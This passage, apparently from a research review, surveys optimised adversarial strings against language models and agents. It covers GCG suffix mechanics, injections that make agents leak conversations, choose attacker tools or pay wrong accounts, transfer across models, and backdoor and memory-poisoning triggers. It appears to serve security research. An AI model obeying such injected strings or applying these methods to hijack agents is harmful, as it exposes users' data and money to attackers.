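For a reading comprehension model, they optimised text around a planted answer. The model then gave exactly that answer to nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. AutoPrompt followed in 2020. In 2023, Zou and colleagues combined the search over all positions with the affirmative target and applied it to chat models trained to refuse.

### Why do the strings work?

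The input to a chat model ends with a few fixed formatting tokens that open the model's turn. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG suffixes work mainly through these tokens. They computed 1,200 suffixes for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tried them on 741 harmful requests. They then took successful jailbreaks and stopped the final formatting tokens from attending to the suffix, which made almost every jailbreak fail. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text stopped the attack only occasionally.

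In the reverse test, the researchers copied the attention output at the final tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

They also measured how much each part of the input contributed to the attention output at the last of these tokens. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer.

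A correlation of that size doesn't rule out other causes, but two interventions support the explanation. The first changed GCG's objective to reward attention to the suffix. The share of requests on which an average suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% in Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% in Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% in Qwen 2.5. The second intervention cut the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's input to the final tokens by 90%. The success rate of a set of GCG jailbreaks fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, while scores on ordinary tests fell by at most about two points.

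These results all concern refusals in models of up to 8 billion parameters. An agent may write several sentences of reasoning before it makes a tool call, and none of the experiments tested whether hijacking the first tokens of its turn is enough to control which call it later makes.

### Better positions and broader searches

If the attack depends on attention, the end of the input may not be the best place for the string. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five tokens at every possible position in 50 harmful prompts, one position at a time, and ran 100 rounds of GCG on Llama 2 for each. The end was not the best position for any of the 50 prompts. The loss tended to be lower at positions that received more attention from the final formatting tokens, and the ranking of positions was similar before and after optimisation. An attacker can therefore measure the attention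 once, in about a fifth of a second, and distribute the tokens accordingly. This raised attack success rates by 14% on average across several versions of GCG. An attacker who sends an invoice would benefit less, because they can choose positions within the invoice but not within the user's request.

GCG also follows a single line of search, so an early choice can lead it to a poor suffix. Xiao and colleagues instead split the usual 500 rounds into ten separate runs of 30 rounds, then picked four of the resulting suffixes and continued each for another 50 rounds. On the Llama 2 model used for the search, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of that gain comes from choosing suffixes based on the hard contexts. When they used this criterion only to pick the four suffixes, the success rate was 55.0%, and when they used it only for the final choice, it was 65.2%.

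Most tokens in a finished suffix are needed for the attack. Mu and colleagues gave each token an adjustable weight and removed those that mattered least. They could remove only 7.5% of a 30-token suffix on average, though in one case they removed 40%. The shorter suffixes worked about as well and took 17% less time to compute. Their median perplexity fell from about 4,580 to 3,490, so they were somewhat less strange as text but still far from natural prose.

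### What changes when the target is a tool call

An attacker who sends an invoice controls only part of a tool result and rarely knows the rest of the input, so they need the universal objective.

The output also has to be exact. A jailbroken model can phrase its answer in many ways, but a tool call with one wrong bracket does nothing, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even a small chance of error at each token matters. If each token of a 30-token call has a 95% chance of being right, the whole call has a 21% chance, which rises to 74% at 99% per token. The attacker can make the task easier by writing the account number in plain text next to the optimised string, so that the model only has to copy it.

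Another difficulty is that GCG searches over tokens, but the attacker delivers text, which the agent's software splits into tokens again. If the search chose "pay" and "ment" as separate tokens, the model may instead receive the single token "payment", which is a different token sequence from the one that scored well. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) excluded tokens that decode to unrecognisable characters, which some models' tokenisers mishandle, and each model's reserved formatting tokens, which would have unpredictable effects in a real product.

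Finally, the attacker has to decide what the target text should be. It could be the call itself or a sentence in which the agent agrees to make the call. Both are awkward if the agent reasons before it acts. The probability of the call is then a sum over every piece of reasoning r that the agent might write first:

P(call | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(call | x, r)

A target that begins with the call increases only the term in which r is empty, and an agent trained to reason first rarely skips its reasoning. A fixed sentence of agreement that suits one agent may also be very unlikely from another, because the style of an agent's reasoning varies with the model, the developer's prompt and the task (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025, *UDora*).

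### Leaking a conversation through a web address

Fu and colleagues used the tool call itself as the target output. Their attack makes a chat agent pick out revealing words from the user's conversation and put them in a web address on the attacker's server. When the agent opens that address, or tries to display an image from it, the server receives the words. The image is a single transparent pixel, so the user sees an empty reply. In their main scenario, the user copies the adversarial string from a website that shares useful prompts, expecting it to, for example, improve a cover letter.

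The correct call is different for every conversation, so the researchers needed a dataset. They took 100 real conversations, had the target model extract keywords from each and wrote out the call that would leak them. Their loss is

L_joint = L + λ · L_syntax

where L is the average loss for the full calls, and L_syntax is the average loss for the part that all the calls share, up to and including the attacker's address. The extra weight λ pushes the search to get the format right first. GCG's usual starting point, a row of exclamation marks, made it almost impossible to find a solution. They started instead from a plain-language instruction padded with punctuation, and then often barred English words from the shortlists so that the finished string would hide its purpose. Most runs took less than a day, on a single graphics processor for the smaller models and on three for the 70-billion-parameter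 Llama 3.1.

The table gives the share of replies that contained a valid call, measured on 100 new conversations with three attempts each. Where two strings were optimised, it gives the result for the better one.

| Model and tool | Handwritten instruction | Optimised string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Nemo, image display | 86% | 90.0% |
| GLM-4, browser, words as a search query | 32.3% | 92.4% |
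| GLM-4, browser, words as a path | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| GLM-4, image display | 0% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1, browser | 72.3% | 81.6% |

In the valid calls, 77% to 90% of the leaked words came from the conversation. Optimisation made a large difference for GLM-4, which often got the format wrong when it followed the handwritten instruction. Mistral Nemo already followed that instruction most of the time, so the main benefit of optimisation was that users could no longer tell what the string did by reading it.

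Fu and colleagues then tried the strings on two commercial products built on related models. Mistral's LeChat produced a valid call in 84.7% of 98 conversations, and 70.1% of the leaked words were genuine. For ChatGLM, the figures were 99.0% and 62.5%. A second set of strings, tested on 25 conversations, targeted personal details such as names and phone numbers. On LeChat, the best of these produced a valid call every time, compared with 44% for a handwritten instruction. Of the items it leaked, 70.4% were personal details, and it captured 41.2% of the personal details in the conversation. On ChatGLM, one string produced valid calls 96% of the time but leaked nothing useful.

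When the attack failed outright, the agents mostly listed the keywords as plain text. Occasionally they wrote the correct tool call inside a code block, where it had no effect.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. The company rated it as medium severity and four days later stopped LeChat from displaying external images, which the researchers confirmed had closed the leak. The change blocked the route by which data left but did not make the model any less responsive to the adversarial string. The researchers first contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September and tried several times to reach it. The team had begun working on the problem when the paper appeared.

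These tests avoid one difficulty the invoice presents, because the string was the user's entire latest message. It had the authority of a user's request, and nothing followed it. The paper suggests hiding such strings in web pages or emails but reports no success rates for that.

### Getting the agent to choose the attacker's tool

An attacker can also publish a tool and let the agent select it in the normal course of a task. An agent with thousands of tools first uses a retriever, a program that finds the few tool descriptions closest in meaning to the task. The language model then picks one of those tools. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, wrote descriptions that get a tool selected at both stages. In the invoice example, the attacker would publish a payment tool, and an agent that chose it would send the attacker the payment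 details.

Their attack, ToolHijacker, assumes that the attacker cannot see or query the victim's model, retriever or tool library, so it uses stand-ins for all of them. It splits the description into two parts. The first gets the tool onto the retriever's list by resembling five sample requests for the task. The second makes the stand-in model choose the tool from that list. The researchers produced each part in two ways:

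- In the gradient-based version, a HotFlip search adjusts the first part and a GCG-like search adjusts the second. The loss for the second part rewards the full output that selects the tool, gives extra weight to the tool's name and penalises unnatural text. The search also moves the tool around in the list, since the attacker cannot know where it will appear.
- In the gradient-free version, a language model summarises the sample requests to make the first part. For the second, it proposes variants, tests them on the stand-in model, keeps the best and tries again with the results as feedback.

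Shi and colleagues tested 14 tasks, each worded 100 ways, on eight models. With a library of 199 legitimate tools, the agents chose the malicious one 79% to 100% of the time. With 9,650 legitimate tools, they chose it 70% to 96% of the time. In the smaller library, GPT-4o chose it 96.4% of the time with the gradient-free version of the attack and 91.9% with the gradient-based version. Five handwritten injections reached at most 32.1% in the same setting, partly because the retriever seldom listed them.

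In a test on one task, a relevant description alone rarely got the tool chosen. With only the first part, the tool always made the list, but GPT-4o chose it at most 5% of the time. With only the second part, the model chose it 63% of the time in the gradient-free version and 16% in the gradient-based one. With both parts, those rates rose to 99% and 95%, respectively.

The gradient-free version succeeded with text written entirely by a language model, so optimised text does not have to look like gibberish. However, the experiments end when the agent names a tool, so they do not measure whether the agent then calls it correctly or what data it passes.

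### Working through the agent's own reasoning

UDora adapts its target text to the agent's reasoning instead of fixing it in advance. It lets the agent reason normally, inserts the name of the attacker's tool or product at the points where it fits best, and searches for a string that makes the agent write the name there itself. Then it lets the agent respond again and repeats the process with the new reasoning, so the target always stays close to something the agent would say.

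To find the best points, Zhang and colleagues give each position j in the response a score:

r_j = (matched tokens + average probability) / (length of the name + 1)

The matched tokens are those at the start of the name that the response already contains at that position. The average probability covers these tokens and the next one the agent would have to write. For a four-token name with two tokens matched and an average probability of 0.6, the score is 2.6 / 5, or 0.52. These probabilities come from the agent's first response, so the method doesn't have to run the model again for each position. It picks up to four positions that do not overlap and fills them either one after another or all at once. As in GCG, it then uses the gradient to find candidate token swaps, but it chooses which candidate to keep using the score above.

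The researchers tested this on two 8-billion-parameter agents, both told to reason before acting. In InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, the string follows an injected request in a tool result. They used 100 cases in which the request alone had failed. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the string is part of a product's title, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks on that product.

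| Test and model | Handwritten injection | GCG with a fixed target | UDora, better of two modes | UDora, any setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 | 57% | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| InjecAgent, Ministral | 2% | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 | 8.5% | 15% | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| WebShop, Ministral | 28.3% | 51.8% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

The paper's main figures come from the last column, which counts a case as a success if any combination of mode and number of positions worked. This gives UDora several attempts at each case and GCG only one. The column before it is fairer but still favors UDora, because it uses the best number of positions, chosen after the results are known. With that number fixed in advance, UDora's better mode succeeded in 88% to 92% of the InjecAgent cases on Llama 3.1, still well above GCG's 77%.

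A third test, in which the user asks for something harmful, supports the explanation for UDora's advantage. On Llama 3.1, GCG succeeded 60.8% of the time and UDora's better mode 89.2%. On Ministral, both succeeded at least about 99% of the time. Ministral tended to issue the call without reasoning first in this test, so a fixed target that begins with the call worked well.

WebShop also tests whether an attacker can override a detail that the user specified, which the poisoning experiments left open. When the attacker's product had one wrong attribute, such as a different brand of shoe from the one requested, the better mode made Llama 3.1 select it in 87% of cases. When the product was in the wrong category and also extremely expensive, the rate fell to 13%. Each figure comes from only 15 cases, but they suggest that a string can override one requirement, such as the account number on an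 otherwise correct invoice, more easily than several at once.

These tests favour the attacker in two ways. The search had access to the model's weights and the full context of each case, and the researchers computed a separate string for each one. In InjecAgent, they also counted an attack as successful when the agent chose the right tool, without checking the arguments, so a transfer to the wrong account number would have counted.

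Zhang and colleagues also attacked an email agent built with Microsoft's AutoGen software on GPT-4o. They did not have the model's weights and so could not compute gradients. Instead, they tested swaps directly, using the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. They put the finished string in an ordinary email asking for the user's recent messages. The agent had instructions to protect the user's privacy and had refused the same request without the string. When the email included the string, the agent fetched the last five emails and sent their contents to the attacker. The paper presents this as a case study and gives no success rate.

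## Does a string optimised on one model work on another?

A string optimised on one model often keeps part of its effect on larger models from the same family, but usually loses nearly all of it on another developer's commercial model. The most recent exceptions are strings that steer an agent towards a tool the attacker has published. Transfer matters for the invoice example because an attacker rarely has the weights of a commercial agent's model.

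### An early claim and an early doubt

When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023, they reported that its suffixes transferred widely. They optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, and tried them on 388 new harmful requests. The better suffix worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4 and 2.6% to Claude 1, but never on Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. Optimising a suffix on a second model family as well raised the rate on Claude 1 to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. The paper's highest figure, 86.6% on GPT-3.5, is the share of requests for which at least one of four suffixes worked. The best single short suffix reached 47.4%.

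Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the optimisation and tested the strings on 13 open models. On three models trained on human or AI preferences, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the strings did not increase harmful answers on average. Strings optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. The team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They saw no contradiction with the earlier results, because they had tested different models and used a stricter judge of harm. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that the strings are "not consistently transferable".

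Some of these failures came from strings that didn't work even on the models they were optimised on, so they give little information about transfer. Meade and colleagues optimised three strings on both Llama 2 models together, and two of the three produced no harmful answers on either model.

### Two searches against the same agents

These were jailbreak experiments, in which any compliant answer counts as a success. Hofer and colleagues tested attacks that must produce a correct tool call. They combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four settings (office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging), giving 80 task pairs. They ran GCG for 800 rounds, with 15 optimised tokens on each side of the attacker's request.

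GCG was compared with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search that needs only query access to the agent. In TAP, GPT-5 writes candidate injections, the agent responds to each, and GPT-5-mini scores the responses from 1 to 10. The search keeps the best candidates, up to eight, and GPT-5 writes three variations of each, using the scores and responses as feedback. It stops after five levels, or sooner if a candidate scores well enough.

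On Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, universal strings from GCG succeeded in 24.1% of trials and those from TAP in 45.2%. Strings built for a single task pair did about as well, at 23.0% and 44.6%. TAP was also faster. It took about 2.4 hours to build a universal string, compared with 21.9 hours for GCG, and 0.6 hours to build a string for one task pair, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG.

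TAP's advantage depends on the model that writes the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them, TAP's universal strings succeeded 10.7% of the time on Qwen3-4B, less than half as often as GCG's, though its single-task strings still succeeded 36.6% of the time.

Three smaller experiments on Qwen3-4B help explain GCG's weaker results:

- **Gradients.** On the Slack and office tasks, choosing candidate swaps at random worked about 33% of the time, compared with 25% when the gradient chose them. Both versions compute the exact loss for each candidate, so random search doesn't free the attacker from needing the model's weights or output probabilities.
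- **Placement.** On the office tasks, strings with optimised text on both sides of the request succeeded about 14% of the time. Putting all 30 tokens before the request cut this to 8%, and putting them all after it cut it to 3%.
- **Target text.** A sentence in which the agent agrees to act was a better target than the exact tool call, with success rates of about 13% and 5%. But the share of task pairs for which at least one of four attempts worked was similar, at 35% and 30%.

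The training set for the universal strings had 18 task pairs and no travel tasks. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's strings lost little of their effect on travel tasks, while GCG's lost more. TAP's strings for GPT-5 worked on new combinations of tasks in the settings used in training, but never on travel tasks.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The 4.7% success rate above came from universal strings that TAP had built by querying GPT-5 itself. Injections that claimed special authority worked well on Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5 often ignored them. It also often responded with a question to the user instead of acting. The successful injections looked like normal parts of the task. In one, a bill listed the attacker's account in its payment instructions. GPT-5 flagged the account number as unusual and requested confirmation, but still included it in its plan. That bill resembles the fraudulent invoice, except that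 in the invoice example the user has already named account B.

### Transfer from a small open model

Hofer and colleagues then ran GCG strings computed on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models:

| Model | Strings for one task pair | Universal strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
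| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

These figures come from 20 of the 80 task pairs, chosen because GCG had found strings for them that worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time, so the source model's rate for single-task strings is 61.3% here but 23.0% over all 80 pairs. The selection avoids the problem in the Llama 2 experiments, where some strings had no effect to transfer. It also partly matches what an attacker would do, since anyone with the source model can discard strings that fail on it. But the attacker can't choose the user's task, so success over all tasks would probably be lower than in the table.

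Within the Qwen family, universal strings kept about three-quarters of their success rate on Qwen3-32B, while single-task strings kept two-fifths. Single-task strings worked about as well on the 235-billion-parameter model as on the 32-billion-parameter one, so model family seems to matter more than size.

However, some of the success on the larger Qwen models may not come from the optimised text. On Qwen3-4B, a plain request with no optimised text worked about 25% of the time on Slack tasks and 20% on banking tasks. The transfer test did not include plain requests on the other models, so it doesn't show how much the optimised text raised their success rates.

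The low figures for GPT-5 are also ambiguous. Since TAP rarely succeeded even with feedback from GPT-5 itself, a string from Qwen3-4B could fail either because it doesn't transfer or because GPT-5 resists most injections. Only an equally strong GCG search on GPT-5 could separate the two explanations, and outsiders can't run one because they don't have GPT-5's weights.

### A tool that offers to help

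Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, report much better transfer to commercial models. Their attacker publishes a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use tools run by third parties. In the tool's description, the attacker presents it as a way to repair corrupted text and instructs the agent to use it after a certain kind of decoding error. The attacker then plants a fake error message containing an optimised string in content the agent will retrieve. In a second version, the attacker presents the tool as a way to resolve contradictions between sources and puts the string in the tool's description, disguised as the name of a method. Zhou and colleagues call these strings triggers, although the attack does not involve poisoning the model.

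The string is optimised to make the agent begin its reasoning by acknowledging the error or contradiction. Without optimisation, the attack became less effective as the task went on. When the researchers themselves inserted a suitable opening into Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning, the attack's success rate rose from zero to around 90% throughout the task. To produce the same opening with a string, they first ran a GCG-like search on each of many contexts, with a penalty for unnatural text. They then merged the results into one universal string, changing one token at a time and keeping changes that improved the average score across contexts.

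They tested the attack on seven multi-step tasks with two or three tools each. They introduced the error or contradiction at every step after the first, which gave 52 cases, and counted a success if the agent selected the attacker's tool at that step. The table gives results for strings optimised on Qwen 2.5 7B and for the best of five other attacks on each model.

| Model | Fake error | Contradiction | Best other attack |
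| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (source) | 75.0% | 78.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.5% | 42.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.2% | 25.0% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.6% | 25.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.6% | 15.4% | 26.9% |

Zhou and colleagues also report that fake-error strings optimised on either Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B remain effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

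The comparison leaves out the most useful control, a similar tool and error message with an unoptimised string. The researchers did run this control on the two source models. On Qwen 2.5 7B it succeeded in 4 of 52 cases, so optimisation accounted for most of the attack's success there. On Llama 3.1 8B it succeeded in 38 of 52 cases (73%), a higher rate than either string transferred from Qwen achieved. The tool's plausible offer of help could therefore account for much of the success on the commercial models. However, in a separate 20-step task on Qwen 2.5 72B, the unoptimised attack's success rate soon fell to almost zero, which suggests that the string does matter on some larger models.

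The strings were also sensitive to the number of tools the model had. In one scenario, a string optimised with three tools worked on the same model in 67% of cases with four or five tools, 33% with eight and none with twenty. Optimising for twenty tools brought the rate back to 67%. These figures are rough because each setting had only six cases, but they show that a string can fail in a new environment even when the model stays the same.

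### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies tested different attacks, and no commercial model appears in both.

| | Hofer and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker controls | Text in a tool result | A tool and its description, and in one version also text in a tool result |
| What surrounds the string | A request unrelated to the user's task | An offer to fix a problem in the user's task |
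| What counts as success | The attacker's action, checked in the simulated environment | Selecting the attacker's tool |
| Commercial targets | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash |

The attack in the second study requires less of the agent, which only has to choose a tool. The attacker's code can then do the harm. In a follow-up test on Qwen 2.5 7B, nearly every case in which the agent selected the tool led to harm, such as a deleted file.

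The second study's agent also has a reason to cooperate, because repairing unreadable text looks like a step in the user's task, much as the payment instructions did in the bill that partly misled GPT-5. This difference seems more likely to explain the results than any general change in how well strings transfer. The sender of the fraudulent invoice could try the same approach by making part of the document look corrupted and publishing a tool that "restores" it with account C as the payee. But the agent would still have to choose account C over the account the user named, and neither study tested whether it would.

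### Why would a string transfer at all?

One possible reason suffixes transfer is shared training data. Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked better on GPT models than on Claude because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) support this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests, and jailbreaks built on the source then transferred better to the target. An attacker with only query access could use the same method to build a better stand-in for a commercial model.

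Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to the strength of the jailbreak on the source model and the similarity between the two models' internal representations. Training one model on another's outputs could increase that similarity. The Qwen results fit this account, as models in that family probably have much in common. The failed transfer between the two Llama 2 models does not clearly count against it, because strings optimised on the larger one raised even its own rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points.

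Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the relevant part of the representation. They used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. If v is this direction, a is the activation for a request alone and a′ is the activation once the suffix is added, the suffix's push away from refusal is

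push = a · v − a′ · v

The researchers computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and tested them on other requests to the same model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by between about 4 and 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

Most of this analysis concerns transfer between requests rather than between models. The push also predicted success when suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, but too few suffixes worked when moved from Qwen to Llama to analyse. The push may matter less for the invoice, since a banking agent has little reason to refuse a payment.

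*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes that a model may represent a nonsensical string much as it represents meaningful text. The study's optimised strings were close in the model's representation to the text they were meant to produce. Readable text might therefore also transfer better, because different models learn to interpret the same language. But readability alone isn't enough, since GPT-5 mostly ignored the readable commands that worked on Qwen3-4B. In *SEAL*, the two versions of the attack did about equally well on the source model but very differently on Qwen3-Max, so the situation that the surrounding text describes may matter as much as the string.

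### What a small source model leaves untested

The low transfer rates to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all come from strings optimised on one 4-billion-parameter model. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that strings optimised on several models at once might transfer better, as they did to Claude 1 in 2023. An attacker with more hardware could also optimise on a much larger open model, such as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen that they used only as a target.

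Suffixes might transfer better when they are optimised on a model that is harder to attack. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more resistant of their two models, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama. Zhou and colleagues also saw better transfer from their more resistant source, which was Qwen. But in both studies the more resistant source was paired with an easier target, which could explain the difference by itself. Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer from resistant models.

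The search was also limited. GCG had 800 rounds and four attempts per task pair, and did no better than random search in the direct comparison. More rounds might not help, because Zou and colleagues found that transfer improved during the first half of a 500-round run, then declined as the suffix became too specific to its source models. An attacker who can query the target could test strings from many stages and runs and keep any that work. Suffixes from other search methods may also transfer better. Hofer and colleagues cite AutoInject, a 2026 method that uses reinforcement learning to generate transferable suffixes and achieves high success rates on several frontier models in AgentDojo.

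## What happens when poisoning and optimised strings are combined?

Combining the two attacks can raise the success rate, especially against a model trained to ignore injected instructions. But the attacker usually has to influence both what the system learns or stores and what it reads later. In one combination, an automated search picks the trigger, and poisoned data teaches the model to obey it. In the other, poisoned data makes the model more willing to follow injected text, either in general or only when the text contains a specific marker. Most experiments measured text outputs rather than actions.

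### Searching for a trigger

*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a search much like the universal version of GCG to find a trigger that makes the attacker's response likely across many texts. The trigger is one or two ordinary words at the end of the text. The researchers put it in 40 of 4,000 instruction-tuning examples (1%) and trained each model on the data twice.

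The table shows how often the models still recognised a negative film review when it contained the trigger. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Model | No attack | Fixed meaningless string | Word suggested by ChatGPT | Searched trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.5% | 3.1% | 56.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.1% | 17.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 94.5% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 8.0% |
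| Flan-T5 11B | 96.1% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 7.5% |

Only the searched trigger worked on all four models. On Llama 2 7B, a meaningless string that needed no search worked better than the searched trigger, though Qiang and colleagues describe their attack as the strongest. In a task that sorted requests into 18 categories, ChatGPT's word was slightly more effective than the searched trigger on both Llama models. The trigger for Llama 2 13B came from the 7B version, so the search doesn't have to use the exact model under attack.

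The comparison does not test the searched trigger on models fine-tuned without poison. The search selected that trigger because it already pushed a model towards the target response, so it may partly work as an ordinary adversarial suffix. This gap matters most for Flan-T5, where 40 poisoned examples taught the models almost nothing about the other two triggers.

### Searching for a trigger that lasts

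Further training on clean examples largely removed these backdoors. In a version of the attack with 60 poisoned examples, this training raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on negative reviews containing the trigger from 10.9% to 98.0%. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, therefore searched for triggers that would survive it.

Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and g_b the gradient on poisoned ones. A small clean training step of size η changes the poisoned loss by about

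ΔL_b ≈ −η · (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and clean training strengthens the backdoor. In the two-weight model, the product is negative because clean examples push b down and poisoned ones push it up. Cui and colleagues use a GCG-like search to find trigger tokens that make the gradients as similar as possible, then fine-tune the model on clean and poisoned examples.

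They compared this trigger with fixed rare tokens and with tokens optimised only to make the target response likely, keeping the trigger length and the proportion of poisoned data the same. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer. Each cell gives attack success rates for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, in that order.

| Trigger | At release | After clean sentiment data | After code and maths data as well |
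| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rare tokens | 100% / 46% / 87% | 70% / 0% / 4% | under 30% / 0% / 2% |
| Searched for the response | 100% / 100% / 100% | 91% / 4% / 77% | 15% / 17% / 29% |
| Searched for similar gradients | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% / 100% |

The last stage also included some of the clean sentiment data. Without that data, the success rate of the most durable trigger fell to 67% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The attacker in this study runs the whole poisoned fine-tuning and publishes the model, so they have much more control than someone who slips examples into another developer's dataset.

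The fixed triggers in both studies may have been weak baselines. The web agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained learned a natural passage as a trigger far more readily than a random string, and their backdoors survived clean fine-tuning without any search for an optimised trigger. Neither Qiang and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tested a natural passage; the closest they came was a single word from ChatGPT. This evidence suggests that an attacker who can train the model on enough poisoned data has little reason to search for a trigger instead of writing a plausible phrase.

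### Triggers that retrieve a poisoned memory

Searching for a trigger string has a clearer purpose when the attacker can't train anything. Many agents store past requests along with their solutions. An encoder turns each new request into a list of numbers, and the agent uses the stored requests with the most similar lists as examples to follow. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a few records to this memory, each pairing a request that contains the trigger with a harmful solution. The encoder wasn't trained to recognise the trigger, so the attacker has to search for one that makes the agent retrieve those records.

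Their search minimises

L_uni + λ · L_cpt

L_uni falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests in the encoder's space, and L_cpt falls as requests with the trigger move closer to one another. If ordinary requests lay between 0 and 10 on a line and all requests with the trigger lay near 50, any new request with the trigger would retrieve the poisoned records, and ordinary requests would not. Two constraints keep the trigger readable and make the agent likely to take the harmful action once it has retrieved the poisoned records.

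The researchers attacked three agents:

- a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences and 20 poisoned ones, which the attack tries to make stop suddenly
- a question-answering agent with 10,000 passages and 4 poisoned ones
- a health-records agent with 700 experiences and 2 poisoned ones, which the attack tries to make delete patient data

These are averages over the three agents, each with two language models and two types of encoder:

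| Method | Agent retrieves only poisoned records | Attack achieves its final effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 63% |
| BadChain, which does not optimise for retrieval | 27% | 42% |
| GCG, optimised for the harmful action | 20% | 39% |

Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, but that matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of the final effect. The abstract also says that less than 0.1% of records were poisoned, but 2 in 700 is about 0.3%.

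Even the 63% may be too high. In one test of the question-answering agent, BadChain filled the retrieved examples with poison only 1.2% of the time and never produced the target action in those cases, yet the test counted its final effect as achieved 45.1% of the time. The same agent got about half its answers wrong without an attack, so ordinary mistakes probably count as successful attacks. The paper does not report the same rate for unattacked agents, which would settle the question.

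AgentPoison also requires the trigger to be in the user's request, which someone sending an invoice doesn't control. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that research on memory poisoning has relied on simplifying assumptions, while real memory systems may store only selected information.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested a more realistic route, in which the attacker adds text to one tool result and the agent's memory system selects what to keep. They compared five memory systems. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then carried out further tasks from AgentDojo. A second model optimised the attacker's text by rewriting it repeatedly based on results from test runs, without using gradients. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in 8–21% of later tasks before optimisation, depending on the memory system, and in 9–46% afterwards.

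The largest gain was with a system called Letta, from 15% to 46%. The agent retrieved the poison only slightly more often, but it acted on the retrieved poison 64% of the time instead of 24%. In longer runs that mixed task types and started with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the optimised text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta.

The attack's success also depends on how closely the user's next request relates to the attacker's goal. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), poisoned memories led to the attacker's action in 3–66% of cases, depending on the model, when the request was close to that goal, and in at most 5% when it was unrelated.

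### Teaching a model to obey injected text

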